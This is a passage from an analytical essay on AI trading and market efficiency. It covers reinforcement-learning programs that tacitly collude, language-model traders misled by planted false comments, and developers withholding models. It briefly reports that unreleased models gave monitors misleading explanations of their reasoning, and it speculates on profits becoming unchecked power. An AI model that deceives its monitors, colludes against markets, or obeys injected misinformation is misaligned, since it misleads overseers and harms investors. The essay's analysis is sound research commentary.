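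In a market with little noise and many inattentive investors, the programs' profits were about 75% of the way from what competing traders would earn to what a cartel would. That was only about 10% more than the competitive profit, because two competing traders already earn most of what a cartel could.

To see this, suppose that an asset usually worth $50 is worth $52 today, and that every million shares the programs buy raise the price by $1. (Inattentive investors largely determine the price impact in this market, so it stays the same whether or not the programs compete.)

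| Two traders | Each buys | Each earns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 667,000 | $444,000 | $51.33 |
| Get 75% of the way to a cartel | 583,000 | $486,000 | $51.17 |
| Form a cartel | 500,000 | $500,000 | $51.00 |

The programs' restraint would leave the price 83 cents too low instead of 67 cents.

If one program buys more than usual, it gains at first but loses more in the next period. Suppose it buys 708,000 shares while its rival still buys 583,000. It earns $502,000, which is $16,000 more than usual, but the price rises to $51.29. In the next period, both programs respond to this unusually high price by placing large orders, as competitors would, and each earns $42,000 less than usual. Economists call responding to the price in this way a *price-trigger strategy*.

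Dou and colleagues checked that the programs had learned such a strategy. They forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program earned more and its rival earned less, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers moved the price with extra noise orders, the programs ignored a small disturbance but reacted about equally strongly to a medium one and a very large one. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

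Neither program predicts that its rival might retaliate. While both still place random orders, they learn that large orders usually do better, so they begin to compete. Competition keeps profits low, which gradually reduces their estimates for large orders but hardly changes those for small orders, because they rarely place any. Eventually small orders have the higher estimates after a normal price, so both programs switch to them and their profits rise. After an unusual price, large orders still have the highest estimates, so the threat of retaliation remains.

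### Programs that learn to be too cautious

A price-trigger strategy works only if traders can tell from the price what their rival did. If there are many noise orders, those orders may be what caused a high price. Prices also reveal too little when there are few inattentive investors, because the market then resembles Kyle's original one, where informed traders have to hide their orders among those of noise traders to make money. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders can't sustain a price-trigger strategy in either case.

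The programs still earned more than competitors would in these markets, because they made the same learning error. Suppose a large order either earns $3 or loses $1, with equal odds, while a small order always earns 50 cents. The large order is better because it earns $1 on average. But if a program gives each new result a weight of 20%, two losses in a row lower its estimate for the large order from $1 to 28 cents. It then switches to small orders and, once it has stopped experimenting, places no more large orders that could correct the estimate. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the program keeps placing large orders, and their results bring it back down. With a weight of 1%, the same two losses would lower the estimate only to 96 cents.

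Both programs therefore become too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order in the noisy market, its rival didn't respond. They attribute this kind of collusion to "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger kind to "artificial intelligence".

The source of the programs' profit also depended on how noisy the market was. With little noise, nearly all of it came from inattentive investors. With a lot of noise, about a fifth came from noise traders, and in an even noisier market, all of it did.

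Collusion through price triggers probably matters less in real markets than in the simulation. In the quiet market, noise orders were typically less than a thousandth of the size of the programs' orders, whereas in Kyle's model a lone informed trader's orders are typically as large as those of the noise traders. But Dou and colleagues gave their programs very little information, and the programs colluded more successfully through price triggers when they also had past orders or a longer price history.

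The learning error should matter less as AI improves. In the noisy market, Dou and colleagues paired crude programs, which gave each new result a weight of 10%, with more accurate ones, which gave it 0.1%. The table shows their profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is an equal share of a cartel's profit.

| Pair of programs | Accurate program | Crude program |
|---|---|---|
| Both crude | | 0.8 each |
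| One of each | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Both accurate | 0.2 each | |

A trader with the only accurate program earned more than its share of a cartel's profit, but lost most of that extra profit when its rival also had an accurate program. This supports wide access. But in another version, the programs could also learn how much weight to give new results, and they tended to settle on crude learning that kept both traders' profits high. Real firms would find it harder to keep to crude learning, since each could gain by secretly buying a better program.

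Adding traders also improved the market, even though they didn't fully compete. When Dou and colleagues increased the number of programs from two to nine, prices reflected more of what the programs knew, compared with a perfect cartel, and noise orders moved prices less. In the quiet market, each program after the fourth brought profits closer to the competitive level. In the noisy market, adding programs brought profits closer to a cartel's, although the paper's theory predicts the opposite.

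### Whether this is collusion, and whether better AI would do it

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say their programs have no "agreement, communication, or intent".

This dispute is partly about what the word "collusion" means. Dou and colleagues call behaviour collusive if traders earn more from it than they would by competing, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. Prices are less accurate whatever we call the behaviour, but the word matters to regulators because they may be unable to punish anyone if there was no agreement.

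Brown describes this as ordinary market behaviour. That fits the overcautious programs quite well, since human traders also avoid large bets after painful losses. It fits the price-trigger strategy less well. Traders ordinarily hold back to limit their price impact, but the competitive benchmark already allows for that, and in the quiet market the programs earned more than it only when they could see the previous price.

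The simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. A program that traded once a second whenever the American stock market was open would need more than three years to reach the lower figure and about 8,500 years to reach the higher one. In slides discussing the paper, Hao Yang, an economist at the Swiss Finance Institute, asked whether anyone would really train a trading program for so long, and whether market conditions would stay the same while it learned. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but then the program would learn to deal with simulated rivals.

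Yang does think the caution itself is robust. He cites a study in which market makers that used Q-learning failed to undercut one another's prices, and his own study, in which Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often. But these programs all learn the same way, and as he points out, they have no model of their opponents and can't reason strategically.

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model has read about cartels and price wars, and it can reason about what a rival will do without first losing money over many trials. This could lead it to compete sooner, or to recognise sooner that holding back would be more profitable. Some evidence suggests that language models coordinate less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models,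 whose behaviour was varied and unpredictable. The Q-learning results show that collusion doesn't require an agreement, but they are a poor guide to how often traders with far more capable AI would collude.

### Learners that get in one another's way

Trading programs can also make prices less accurate even when they don't limit their trading. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used a more advanced kind of reinforcement learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, so their programs could respond to small differences in prices and adjust their holdings smoothly. The programs traded ten American shares in a simulated market where other investors' demand was estimated from real data. They couldn't see anything that depended on past trades, which ruled out price-trigger strategies.

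Gufler and colleagues compared the programs with ideal traders who had the same public information but also understood exactly how the market worked. The programs learned the right general rules. They bought more when public information pointed to higher returns, and held a smaller fraction of their wealth in a share when they were rich enough to move its price. They also made prices more accurate and the market more liquid.

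But the more programs there were, and the more money they had, the further they fell short of the ideal. Suppose one program buys a share as an experiment and pushes up the price. Another program that already owns the share makes a profit, and may treat that profit as evidence that it was right to buy. Each program's experiments add noise to the results that the others learn from. Gufler and colleagues call this a *learning externality*, since each program makes it harder for the others to learn but doesn't bear that harm itself.

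These programs traded too much, unlike the overcautious programs of Dou and colleagues, which traded too little. When more competitors entered, the programs increased their positions by more than the ideal traders would have. This lowered their profits, and prices remained easier to predict than they should have been.

This problem only slightly weakens the case for wide access, because the programs still improved the market, though by less than they could have. It suggests that a fund which tests its program alone on past prices will overestimate its profits, because no other program was experimenting in that market. A sole holder running many copies that learned separately would have the same problem, but it could coordinate their experiments, which competing firms can't easily do.

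### When agreement helps and when it misleads

Language models that have finished training don't need to experiment like this, but their decisions may be too similar. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated market with noise traders and copies of one language model. The asset was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. The models received a noisy estimate of this value, and orders moved the price.

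The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the value. With no noise traders left, the average error was $1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded most cautiously when price and value differed, so it corrected the price least.

This fits the theory that competition makes prices accurate, although the simulation left out the hardest part, which is discovering what the asset is worth. The models only had to accept the estimate and trade on it.

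Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what each model read in every round. All of the comments claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the model to trade on a lower one. If the estimate was $120, a model that believed the comments would value the asset at roughly $92 to $96, and would sell it at $100 when it should have been buying. In a market with only language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three models always traded in the right direction.

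Agreement among the models therefore became dangerous when they shared false information. Noise traders make many mistakes too, but their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose that each trader's orders contain an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between any two traders' errors is $c$. The average error of $N$ traders then has a variance of

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\sigma^2}{N} + c\,\sigma^2.$$

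The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't depend on $N$. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term by asking seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios and removing the part of each answer that responded to the gap between price and value. One model's remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over ten such models would reduce this to about 0.011, and averaging over a million would reduce it to 0.010. If the models were independent, averaging over ten would reduce the variance to 0.002.

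Buying models from different companies may not make traders behave less alike. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behaviour was, while having the same developer made no clear difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 21 pairs Ross and colleagues compared come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. The remaining behaviour also isn't necessarily mistaken, since two good models might both respond sensibly to the same price trend.

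The experiment with false comments probably exaggerates the danger in real markets. It tested whether models would obey bad instructions as much as whether they would misjudge evidence. Real funds also use different data and give their models different tasks. In the latest draft of the study by Chen, Sialm and Xu, the returns of AI-driven hedge funds hardly moved together. In a real market, a trader who didn't believe the comments could also buy the asset cheaply and help correct its price.

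The sole holder of a better AI could profit when everyone else's AI makes the same mistake. If a false story led the other AIs to value a $120 share at $96, the holder could buy it for up to $24 less than it was worth. The holder could even spread the false story. Wide access to an AI that is easy to mislead might give the owner of a better one more to exploit, though the owner would have to be able to hold the shares until the price recovered.

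### Markets that fail to settle

Ross and colleagues' simulated market always executed the models' orders. In many real markets, a trade happens only when a buyer and a seller accept the same price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could trade this way, using an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962.

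Eleven buyers each want one unit of a good, and eleven sellers each have one to sell. The buyers have different maximum prices, from $0.75 to $3.25, and the sellers have minimum prices over the same range. No trader knows anyone else's limit. In theory, six units should change hands at $2.00, giving the traders a combined gain of $7.50. Smith's human traders came close to this within a few rounds.

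Struski and colleagues replaced the people with copies of GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each market ten times. Each round had up to 300 turns, and in each turn a randomly chosen agent could make or accept an offer. The table shows the fifth and last round. Price spread is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Share of possible gain |
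|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6 | $2.00 | 0% | 100% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

None of the three groups reached the theoretical result. The smallest model came closest, and only its prices moved steadily towards $2.00 over the five rounds.

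GPT-5.4 did badly because it haggled too long. Its agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and accepted an offer only when the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. Many rounds ended before that happened, so a buyer willing to pay $3.00 could end up with nothing while trying to save another cent. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they traded more often, but their prices varied more.

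Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to compare larger and smaller models, so we shouldn't conclude that more capable models make markets worse. More turns might have allowed more trades. The agents also had no instructions on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. A firm could presumably fix much of this with clearer instructions or an ordinary program that places the orders.

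The experiment raises a problem for anyone trying to detect collusion. Other researchers have treated high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs that language models are colluding. Struski and colleagues saw both in markets where the models may just have been bad at trading. To show that models collude, a researcher first needs to know what prices they would reach without colluding.

### Prices that people can't interpret

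Prices have to be accurate, but they also have to be useful to people who don't have the best AI. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, argued at the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026 that AI might make prices much harder to learn from.

Economists usually worry about *asymmetric information*, where one trader knows something that another doesn't, but both think about the market in the same terms. If you suspect that someone has seen tomorrow's interest rate decision, you still know what the decision could be and how it would affect bond prices. Brunnermeier uses the term *asymmetric understanding* for a deeper gap, where one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads the first side's decisions. An AI trained on human writing might understand human traders well, even if no human could translate the AI's reasons into familiar ideas.

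His example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first thought was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Once the commentators understood the move, the asymmetry was gone. In a market, that understanding might come only after the AI had taken its profit.

Suppose an oil company's share price falls by 5%. If human analysts are selling, an investor can guess that they heard about a disappointing well and check whether shares in other companies drilling nearby are falling too. If AI traders are selling because of a pattern that nobody can describe, the investor can't tell whether to sell as well, ignore the fall or buy. Brunnermeier thinks the interaction of many such traders would be even harder to interpret than the behaviour of one.

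Less equipped traders would also have a reason to leave if they could no longer work out what prices reveal. In ordinary markets, prices reveal part of what informed traders know, which gives uninformed investors some protection. Without that protection, they face adverse selection they can't judge. Brunnermeier expects some of them to withdraw or move to separate markets that exclude AI traders, which would reduce liquidity. Those who stay may be less willing to buy during a crash, since they can't tell whether the price has fallen too far. He proposes keeping a separate market for slow, simple trading, so that people can keep trading if the AI-driven one fails.

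But people don't always need to understand a trader to learn from its orders. The market maker in the simulation of Dou and colleagues sets prices by estimating from past data how orders relate to values, without any information about how the programs choose their orders. Brunnermeier notes that doctors relied on aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. He argues, however, that an AI trader, unlike aspirin, can change its behaviour as soon as others learn to predict it. The danger therefore depends on how quickly AI traders change their strategies, which he does not estimate.

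Brunnermeier describes an extreme scenario so that regulators can prepare for it. He thinks AI's benefits to finance, such as cheaper advice and better fraud detection, will probably outweigh the risks.

### What counts against wide access

The simulations by Dou and colleagues are the strongest evidence against the claim that traders with the same AI will necessarily compete away their profits. But even a perfect cartel earns no more in total than one trader with the same information would earn alone. In the example of the $52 asset, nine competing traders would make $360,000 together, while a perfect cartel of nine would make $1.00 million, the same as a sole holder. At worst, then, wide access would not reduce the losses of people who trade against informed traders. It would still divide the profit among nine traders, which matters if the worry is that one actor will become too powerful.

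The learning externality and the stalled auctions also weaken the prediction that prices will become almost perfectly accurate. But these are problems with particular programs, and the programs' owners would earn more by fixing them, whereas a cartel's members have no such incentive to end their collusion.

Shared false beliefs are a different kind of risk. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, wide access improved prices as long as the models' information was good, but when the information was bad, the models' agreement made prices far worse. A sole holder could not cause this failure, because it requires many traders to trust the same AI. Asymmetric understanding could arise under either arrangement, but it would probably be worse with a sole holder, because other traders would have no comparable AI to help them interpret the holder's orders.

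## Whether the leading developer would trade on its AI or sell access to it

What the developer of the best AI does with it will largely determine whether markets end up with a sole holder or with wide access. The developer could trade for itself, rent the AI to a few funds, rent a weaker version to everybody, or invest other people's money. Economists have compared these options since the 1980s, though for someone who owns a valuable forecast rather than an AI.

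### What the owner of a forecast should do with it

Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer wrote the founding papers on this subject. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) starts from the fact that anyone who buys a forecast and trades on it moves the price, which reveals part of the forecast to people who haven't paid. The seller can often earn more by adding a different random error to each customer's copy. Customers then trade less aggressively, and each still knows something the others don't.

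In the earlier example from Kyle's model, a lone trader who knows a share's value expects to make $1.00 million in a single round. Suppose the owner of the forecast can charge customers everything they expect to earn from it.

| What the owner does | Owner's income |
|---|---|
| Trades alone, or sells to one fund | $1.00 million |
| Sells the exact forecast to two funds | $0.94 million |
| Sells the exact forecast to 100 funds | $0.20 million |
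| Sells 100 blurred forecasts | $0.71 million |

Each blurred forecast explains only 2% of the variance in the share's value, so it's nearly useless by itself. But selling 100 of them earns more than three times as much as selling 100 exact copies.

Trading alone still earns the most in this model because it leaves out risk. *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1988) models an owner who can trade on information, sell it or do both. The most profitable choice depends on how well the owner can bear risk compared with its customers. Suppose a forecast justifies a bet that gains $1 billion on average but could lose $3 billion. A fund with $2 billion can't safely make that bet, but a hundred funds could split it, each risking $30 million.

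García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, find that a seller whose customers dislike risk does best by selling either very imprecise information to as many traders as possible, as a newsletter does, or the most precise information it can to a small number. Selling widely is better when spreading the risk matters more than avoiding competition between customers.

The owner could also run a fund. In *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990), customers buy shares in a portfolio that the owner manages, and never see the forecast. The owner therefore controls how heavily anyone trades on it. But if the owner charges the same price for every share, customers keep some of the benefit that the owner could have captured by selling the forecast directly. Which method earns more depends on how much the market price reveals about the forecast.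 With more flexible pricing, such as an entry fee on top of the share price, the fund always earns more, at least when customers are alike and have no private information.

Selling forecasts becomes less attractive over time. *Information Sales and Insider Trading* (Cespa) compares an analyst who sells forecasts with an insider who trades on them. The analyst competes with their own earlier sales, because a customer who bought yesterday's forecast already knows most of today's. The analyst therefore loses some control over how quickly the information reaches prices, and the market becomes more liquid and its prices more informative than with the insider. So even a monopolist that sells its forecasts can produce some of the benefits people expect from wide access.

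An AI developer that trades alone would keep its best model to itself. It could instead sell access to a few customers through a restricted release, or offer the public an older or deliberately weakened model, the equivalent of the blurred version. Like the fund, it could also sell finished work, such as a drug design or an investment return, without letting customers use the model.

However, a share-price forecast is valuable only to traders, whereas people will pay for an AI to write software, answer customers and read contracts. Most of these buyers don't compete with the developer for mispriced shares, but hedge funds do. *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (2025) studies this kind of conflict, in which a monopolist sells information to a buyer it also competes with. A developer might try to sell its AI for everything except trading by training it to refuse to forecast prices.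 But a hedge fund could ask the AI to estimate a retailer's sales without mentioning shares, so the restriction probably wouldn't fully work.

### When a rival has the same AI

In Kyle's model, a monopolist has no reason to create competitors by selling its forecasts, but a trader that already has a competitor does. *The Incentive to Sell Financial Market Information* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1995) shows that selling a forecast commits the seller and its buyers, as a group, to trading aggressively, which makes rivals trade less.

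In the running example, two identical traders earn $471,000 each. If one of them also sells the forecast to another fund, three traders earn $289,000 each, and the seller collects its customer's profit as well, for a total of $577,000. If each of the original traders sells to a different fund, there are four traders and each seller collects $400,000. Both sellers would earn more if neither sold, but each earns more by selling, whether or not the other sells.

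A developer that withheld its AI would also give up its other customers. The next table uses invented monthly profits to illustrate the choice for two developers, A and B, whose AI is equally good. Each either withholds its AI and trades, or sells access to everybody.

| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | $0.5 billion each | A nothing, B $5 billion |
| **A sells** | A $5 billion, B nothing | $2 billion each |

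If both developers keep their AIs to themselves, they compete for the same trades and little profit is left. If only one sells access, it gets all the customers, and the traders among them make prices too accurate for the other developer to profit. If both sell, they have to compete on price. Each developer earns more by selling, whatever the other does. Even if the two AIs learned to trade less aggressively, and each developer made $4 billion from trading, either could make $5 billion by selling access instead.

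A long lead, however, could make withholding the AI more profitable than selling access. Suppose B needs several months to catch up, and A could meanwhile make $8 billion a month by trading alone, $3 billion more than by selling. Suppose also that, because A spent those months trading instead of winning customers, it earns $1 billion a month less for two years after B arrives, a loss of $24 billion. Withholding then pays only if the lead lasts longer than eight months. With a lead of four months, about the lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models, A would lose $12 billion by withholding. With a lead of a year, it would gain $12 billion.

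The result depends heavily on the $8 billion a month, or almost $100 billion a year, which is more than twice what Jane Street made from trading in 2025. If A made less than $5 billion a month by trading, no lead would be long enough.

Fear of misuse can make both developers withhold their AIs. Suppose customers' misuse would cost any developer that sold its AI $6 billion a month, in lawsuits, lost contracts and harm that the developer wants to prevent. Selling would then lose money in every case. But if A mainly cares about preventing the harm, and B sells an equally dangerous AI anyway, A achieves little by withholding its own. A developer that is well ahead can therefore be cautious more easily, and it could also gain the most from trading.

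A developer can also sell one model and trade on a better one. In the earlier calculation, a leader kept half of its trading profit when everybody else had an AI that explained three quarters of the variance. A would then keep $4 billion of its $8 billion a month. If the public model brought in another $4.5 billion, A would make $8.5 billion, more than it could by only trading or only selling. A developer with millions of customers can therefore still have a sole holder's advantage, depending on how far its private model is ahead of its public one.

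### What selling access earns now

Anthropic's share prospectus gives the best public figures. The company had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It still made an operating loss of $693 million. Half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but annual figures, such as the $4.59 billion of revenue for 2025, have to be audited. The company's total loss was $80.7 billion, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* attributes this largely to a rise in the value of bonds convertible into its shares.

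Anthropic therefore took in about $2.7 billion a month. Jane Street made about $5.7 billion a month from trading in the first seven months of 2026, according to press reports. The best trading firm earns more than a leading AI developer earns from selling access, and probably keeps far more of it as profit. This supports Ethan Mollick's claim that trading would pay better than selling access.

But a developer that stopped selling access to its AI wouldn't automatically get Jane Street's revenue, which doesn't come only from good forecasts. The developer would also be giving up a business that is growing much faster than Jane Street. If Anthropic's revenue doubled once more, it would roughly match Jane Street's.

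The developer's owners could also lose a lot of money if it traded on its AI instead of selling access. Some unnamed current and prospective investors informally valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, according to The Straits Times, citing Reuters. At that value, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $15 billion. Investors who paid for a company that sells AI might pay much less for one that had turned away its customers to trade in secret.

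A developer that needs money can also sell its own shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, more than Jane Street's trading revenue for all of 2025. The company could get this money at once, without having to find mispriced shares. In return, it has to publish accounts. A listed company could hide a small trading profit among its other income, but hiding one as large as its sales would require fraud.

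The incentives are different if the developer has already decided not to release the model, because it then doesn't have to choose between trading and selling. It has already paid to train the model, so any trading profit is better than none. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) warns investors that models held back for safety generate no revenue. That lack of revenue might also tempt a developer to trade.

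### Betting on one's own inventions

A developer knows what it is about to release, which gives it an advantage in the market even without a superhuman forecaster. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of advantage in 1971, in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*. It lets an inventor make money even from an invention that everybody copies. His example was Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin and spent years in court trying to defend his patent. Whitney could have bought land suitable for growing cotton before he announced the machine, and profited when the land's price rose.

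Hirshleifer argued that this profit may have little to do with how useful the invention is. When Whitney buys land cheaply from a farmer who hasn't heard about the machine, he gains what the farmer loses. The chance to make such bets could lead people to spend more on research than the results are worth to society. Hirshleifer also noted that an inventor who has placed the bet wants the news to spread, since the price moves only when other people believe it.

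AI releases can move share prices sharply. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Someone who had shorted $1 billion of the shares at the previous close would have made about $170 million.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so it was unusually well placed to bet against Nvidia's shares before releasing its R1 model. There is no public evidence that either company did so. The bet would also have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because Nvidia's price didn't collapse immediately when R1 came out. A trader who knew the release date would still have had to guess when investors would react, and whether they would conclude that cheaper AI meant demand for fewer chips or more.

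Wide access doesn't remove this advantage. If every fund had the same AI, they could all work out how a new model would affect software companies' profits, but only the developer would know for certain that it was releasing the model on Tuesday.

### What the law allows, and what staff have done

American law generally bans trading on private information only when doing so breaches a duty, for example to the company whose shares the trader buys, or to an employer whose secrets the trader uses. A developer that sold another company's shares short before launching a competing product would generally not breach a duty, because its release plans are its own. Its legal position would be much weaker if it used something a customer had told it in confidence, or traded its own listed shares before an announcement. European Union law is stricter, because it can prohibit trading on inside information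 even if the trader has breached no duty. Trading on forecasts that an AI makes from public information is normally legal in both places.

Employees have much less freedom to trade than the company does. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using confidential data to bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. The alleged bets were on Google's list of the year's most popular searches rather than an AI release.

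OpenAI has confirmed that it fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. The company didn't name the employee or disclose the bets, so we don't know whether they were about its releases. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events, including the launch dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora, based on signs such as how new the account was and how much money was at stake. These signs suggest insider trading, but an outsider who followed rumours closely could produce the same pattern. No public case yet proves that an AI laboratory's employee bet on its releases.

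Staff face growing legal risk. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among information that could get employees into trouble. In October a federal court let the first criminal case over insider trading on prediction markets proceed, against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. The judge ruled that commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The court left open until trial whether prediction-market contracts count as swaps, the kind of derivative this law regulates.

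### Models that developers kept back in 2026

Developers restricted or withheld several of their strongest models in 2026, and gave safety as the reason. The news site Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release one model only to a few companies, through a programme for trusted users in cybersecurity. Anthropic's comparable model, Mythos Preview, could find "tens of thousands" of security flaws, while the company's last public model had found about 500.

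In August Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI delayed its Astra model that month. It then decided to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This limited release resembles Admati and Pfleiderer's blurred version, although OpenAI limited access to prevent attacks, not to protect a trading profit.

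The gap may have widened since then. In November, Mills reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold models back even at a cost to itself.

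Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises a proposal to keep the best models inside the companies and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This is close to Admati and Pfleiderer's indirect sale, since customers would benefit from the model without controlling it. The proposal would also make a private lead permanent. A developer that withholds a model purely for safety has the same opportunity to trade on it as one that withholds it out of greed.

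We can't tell how large that lead would be in financial markets, because the breakthroughs Mills describes were in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Her sources also said that the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in tests, and that some gave their monitors misleading explanations of their reasoning. A developer would be reckless to give such a model a brokerage account. It could still have people place orders based on the model's forecasts, but those forecasts might be misleading too.

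There is no public evidence that any AI developer has traded on an unreleased model. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders can't see what a developer asks its own models. But a trading operation large enough to matter would need brokers, accountants and at least a few engineers, any of whom might reveal it. More than two dozen people told a reporter about the models themselves.

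## Whether trading profits could become power that nobody can check

Suppose a developer secretly used an unreleased model to trade and made $100 billion a year, which is within the rough range of what a far better trader could take from markets. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the developer would still have to turn that money into something that rivals couldn't match and governments couldn't take away.

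### What $100 billion a year would buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, an average of $181 billion each, according to Tom's Hardware. The trader's profit would cover a little over half of that average. Matching the combined spending of all four would take more than seven times the profit, and none of them dominates the world.

The trader might not need to outspend anyone if its AI was already better. It would mainly need enough money to stay ahead. Funding itself from trading profits would also let it keep quiet about what it was building, whereas a developer that raises money from investors has to tell them.

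The trader could buy some kinds of power quickly. Some investors informally valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in October. At that valuation, the trader's annual profit of $100 billion would buy about 7% of the company, if its owners would sell at that price. Political influence is cheaper. A $1 billion lobbying campaign would use up 1% of the trader's annual profit.

Other things take longer or aren't for sale. When chips are scarce, a buyer who offers more mostly takes them from other customers and pushes up the price, since new factories take years to build. Voters and courts may not accept a company's authority just because it is rich. A company can hire guards, but no government is likely to let it hire an army. A court can also order banks and brokers to freeze the accounts that hold most of its wealth.

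### Profits that pay for a better AI

The holder could try to get around these limits by spending its profits on computing power. This would improve the AI, the better AI would earn more, and the holder could then buy even more computing power.

Whether this loop speeds up or stalls depends on how much extra profit the extra computing power brings. Suppose $10 billion of chips earns the holder $20 billion in a year, the chips last one year, and the holder spends all its earnings on new ones. If doubling the computing power always doubled the profit, annual profits would rise from $20 billion to $40 billion to $80 billion and keep doubling.

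Now suppose that it takes four times the computing power to double the profit. If the holder spends $C$ billion dollars on chips, it earns

$$20\sqrt{\frac{C}{10}}$$

billion. Profits then rise from $20 billion to $28 billion to $34 billion, and level off at $40 billion, which is just enough to replace the chips that earned it. If chips lasted four years, profits would level off at $160 billion. The loop can only run away if doubling the computing power at least doubles the profit.

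These numbers are invented, but they help to show which step most limits the loop. At first, scarce chips and unfinished data centres would slow it. In the long run, the bigger obstacle is turning a better AI into larger trading profits, because the holder can only collect what other people lose through mispriced assets. An AI that improved enough might escape this limit by designing better chips or inventing new products, and the loop could then continue without being driven by trading.

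### If AI replaces labour

Money might buy more power in future than it does now. Today, a rich person who wants to build a rocket or develop a drug has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise, and often care about something other than pay. Some writers on AI argue that this obstacle will disappear once AI can do nearly all human work, because anyone who can afford the computers could run thousands of copies of the best engineer.

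The same change would weaken an important check on the powerful. Governments have to listen to workers and soldiers because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders. They would have much less reason to listen if machines did both jobs. On this view, people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour could keep their advantage permanently, so a fortune made in the few years before then would be far more valuable than it looked.

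But this argument favours everybody who already owns capital, and even a trillion dollars is less than 1% of the value of the world's listed shares. If many people can rent AI workers, the trader's rivals can rent them too. The argument also assumes that governments will keep protecting property. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work might not depend on the trader either, and could take the trader's money.

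The argument is strongest if the trader also has the only AI that can replace human workers, because nobody else could then buy the same labour. But the owner of such an AI would be extremely powerful even without trading.

### The Hunts and silver

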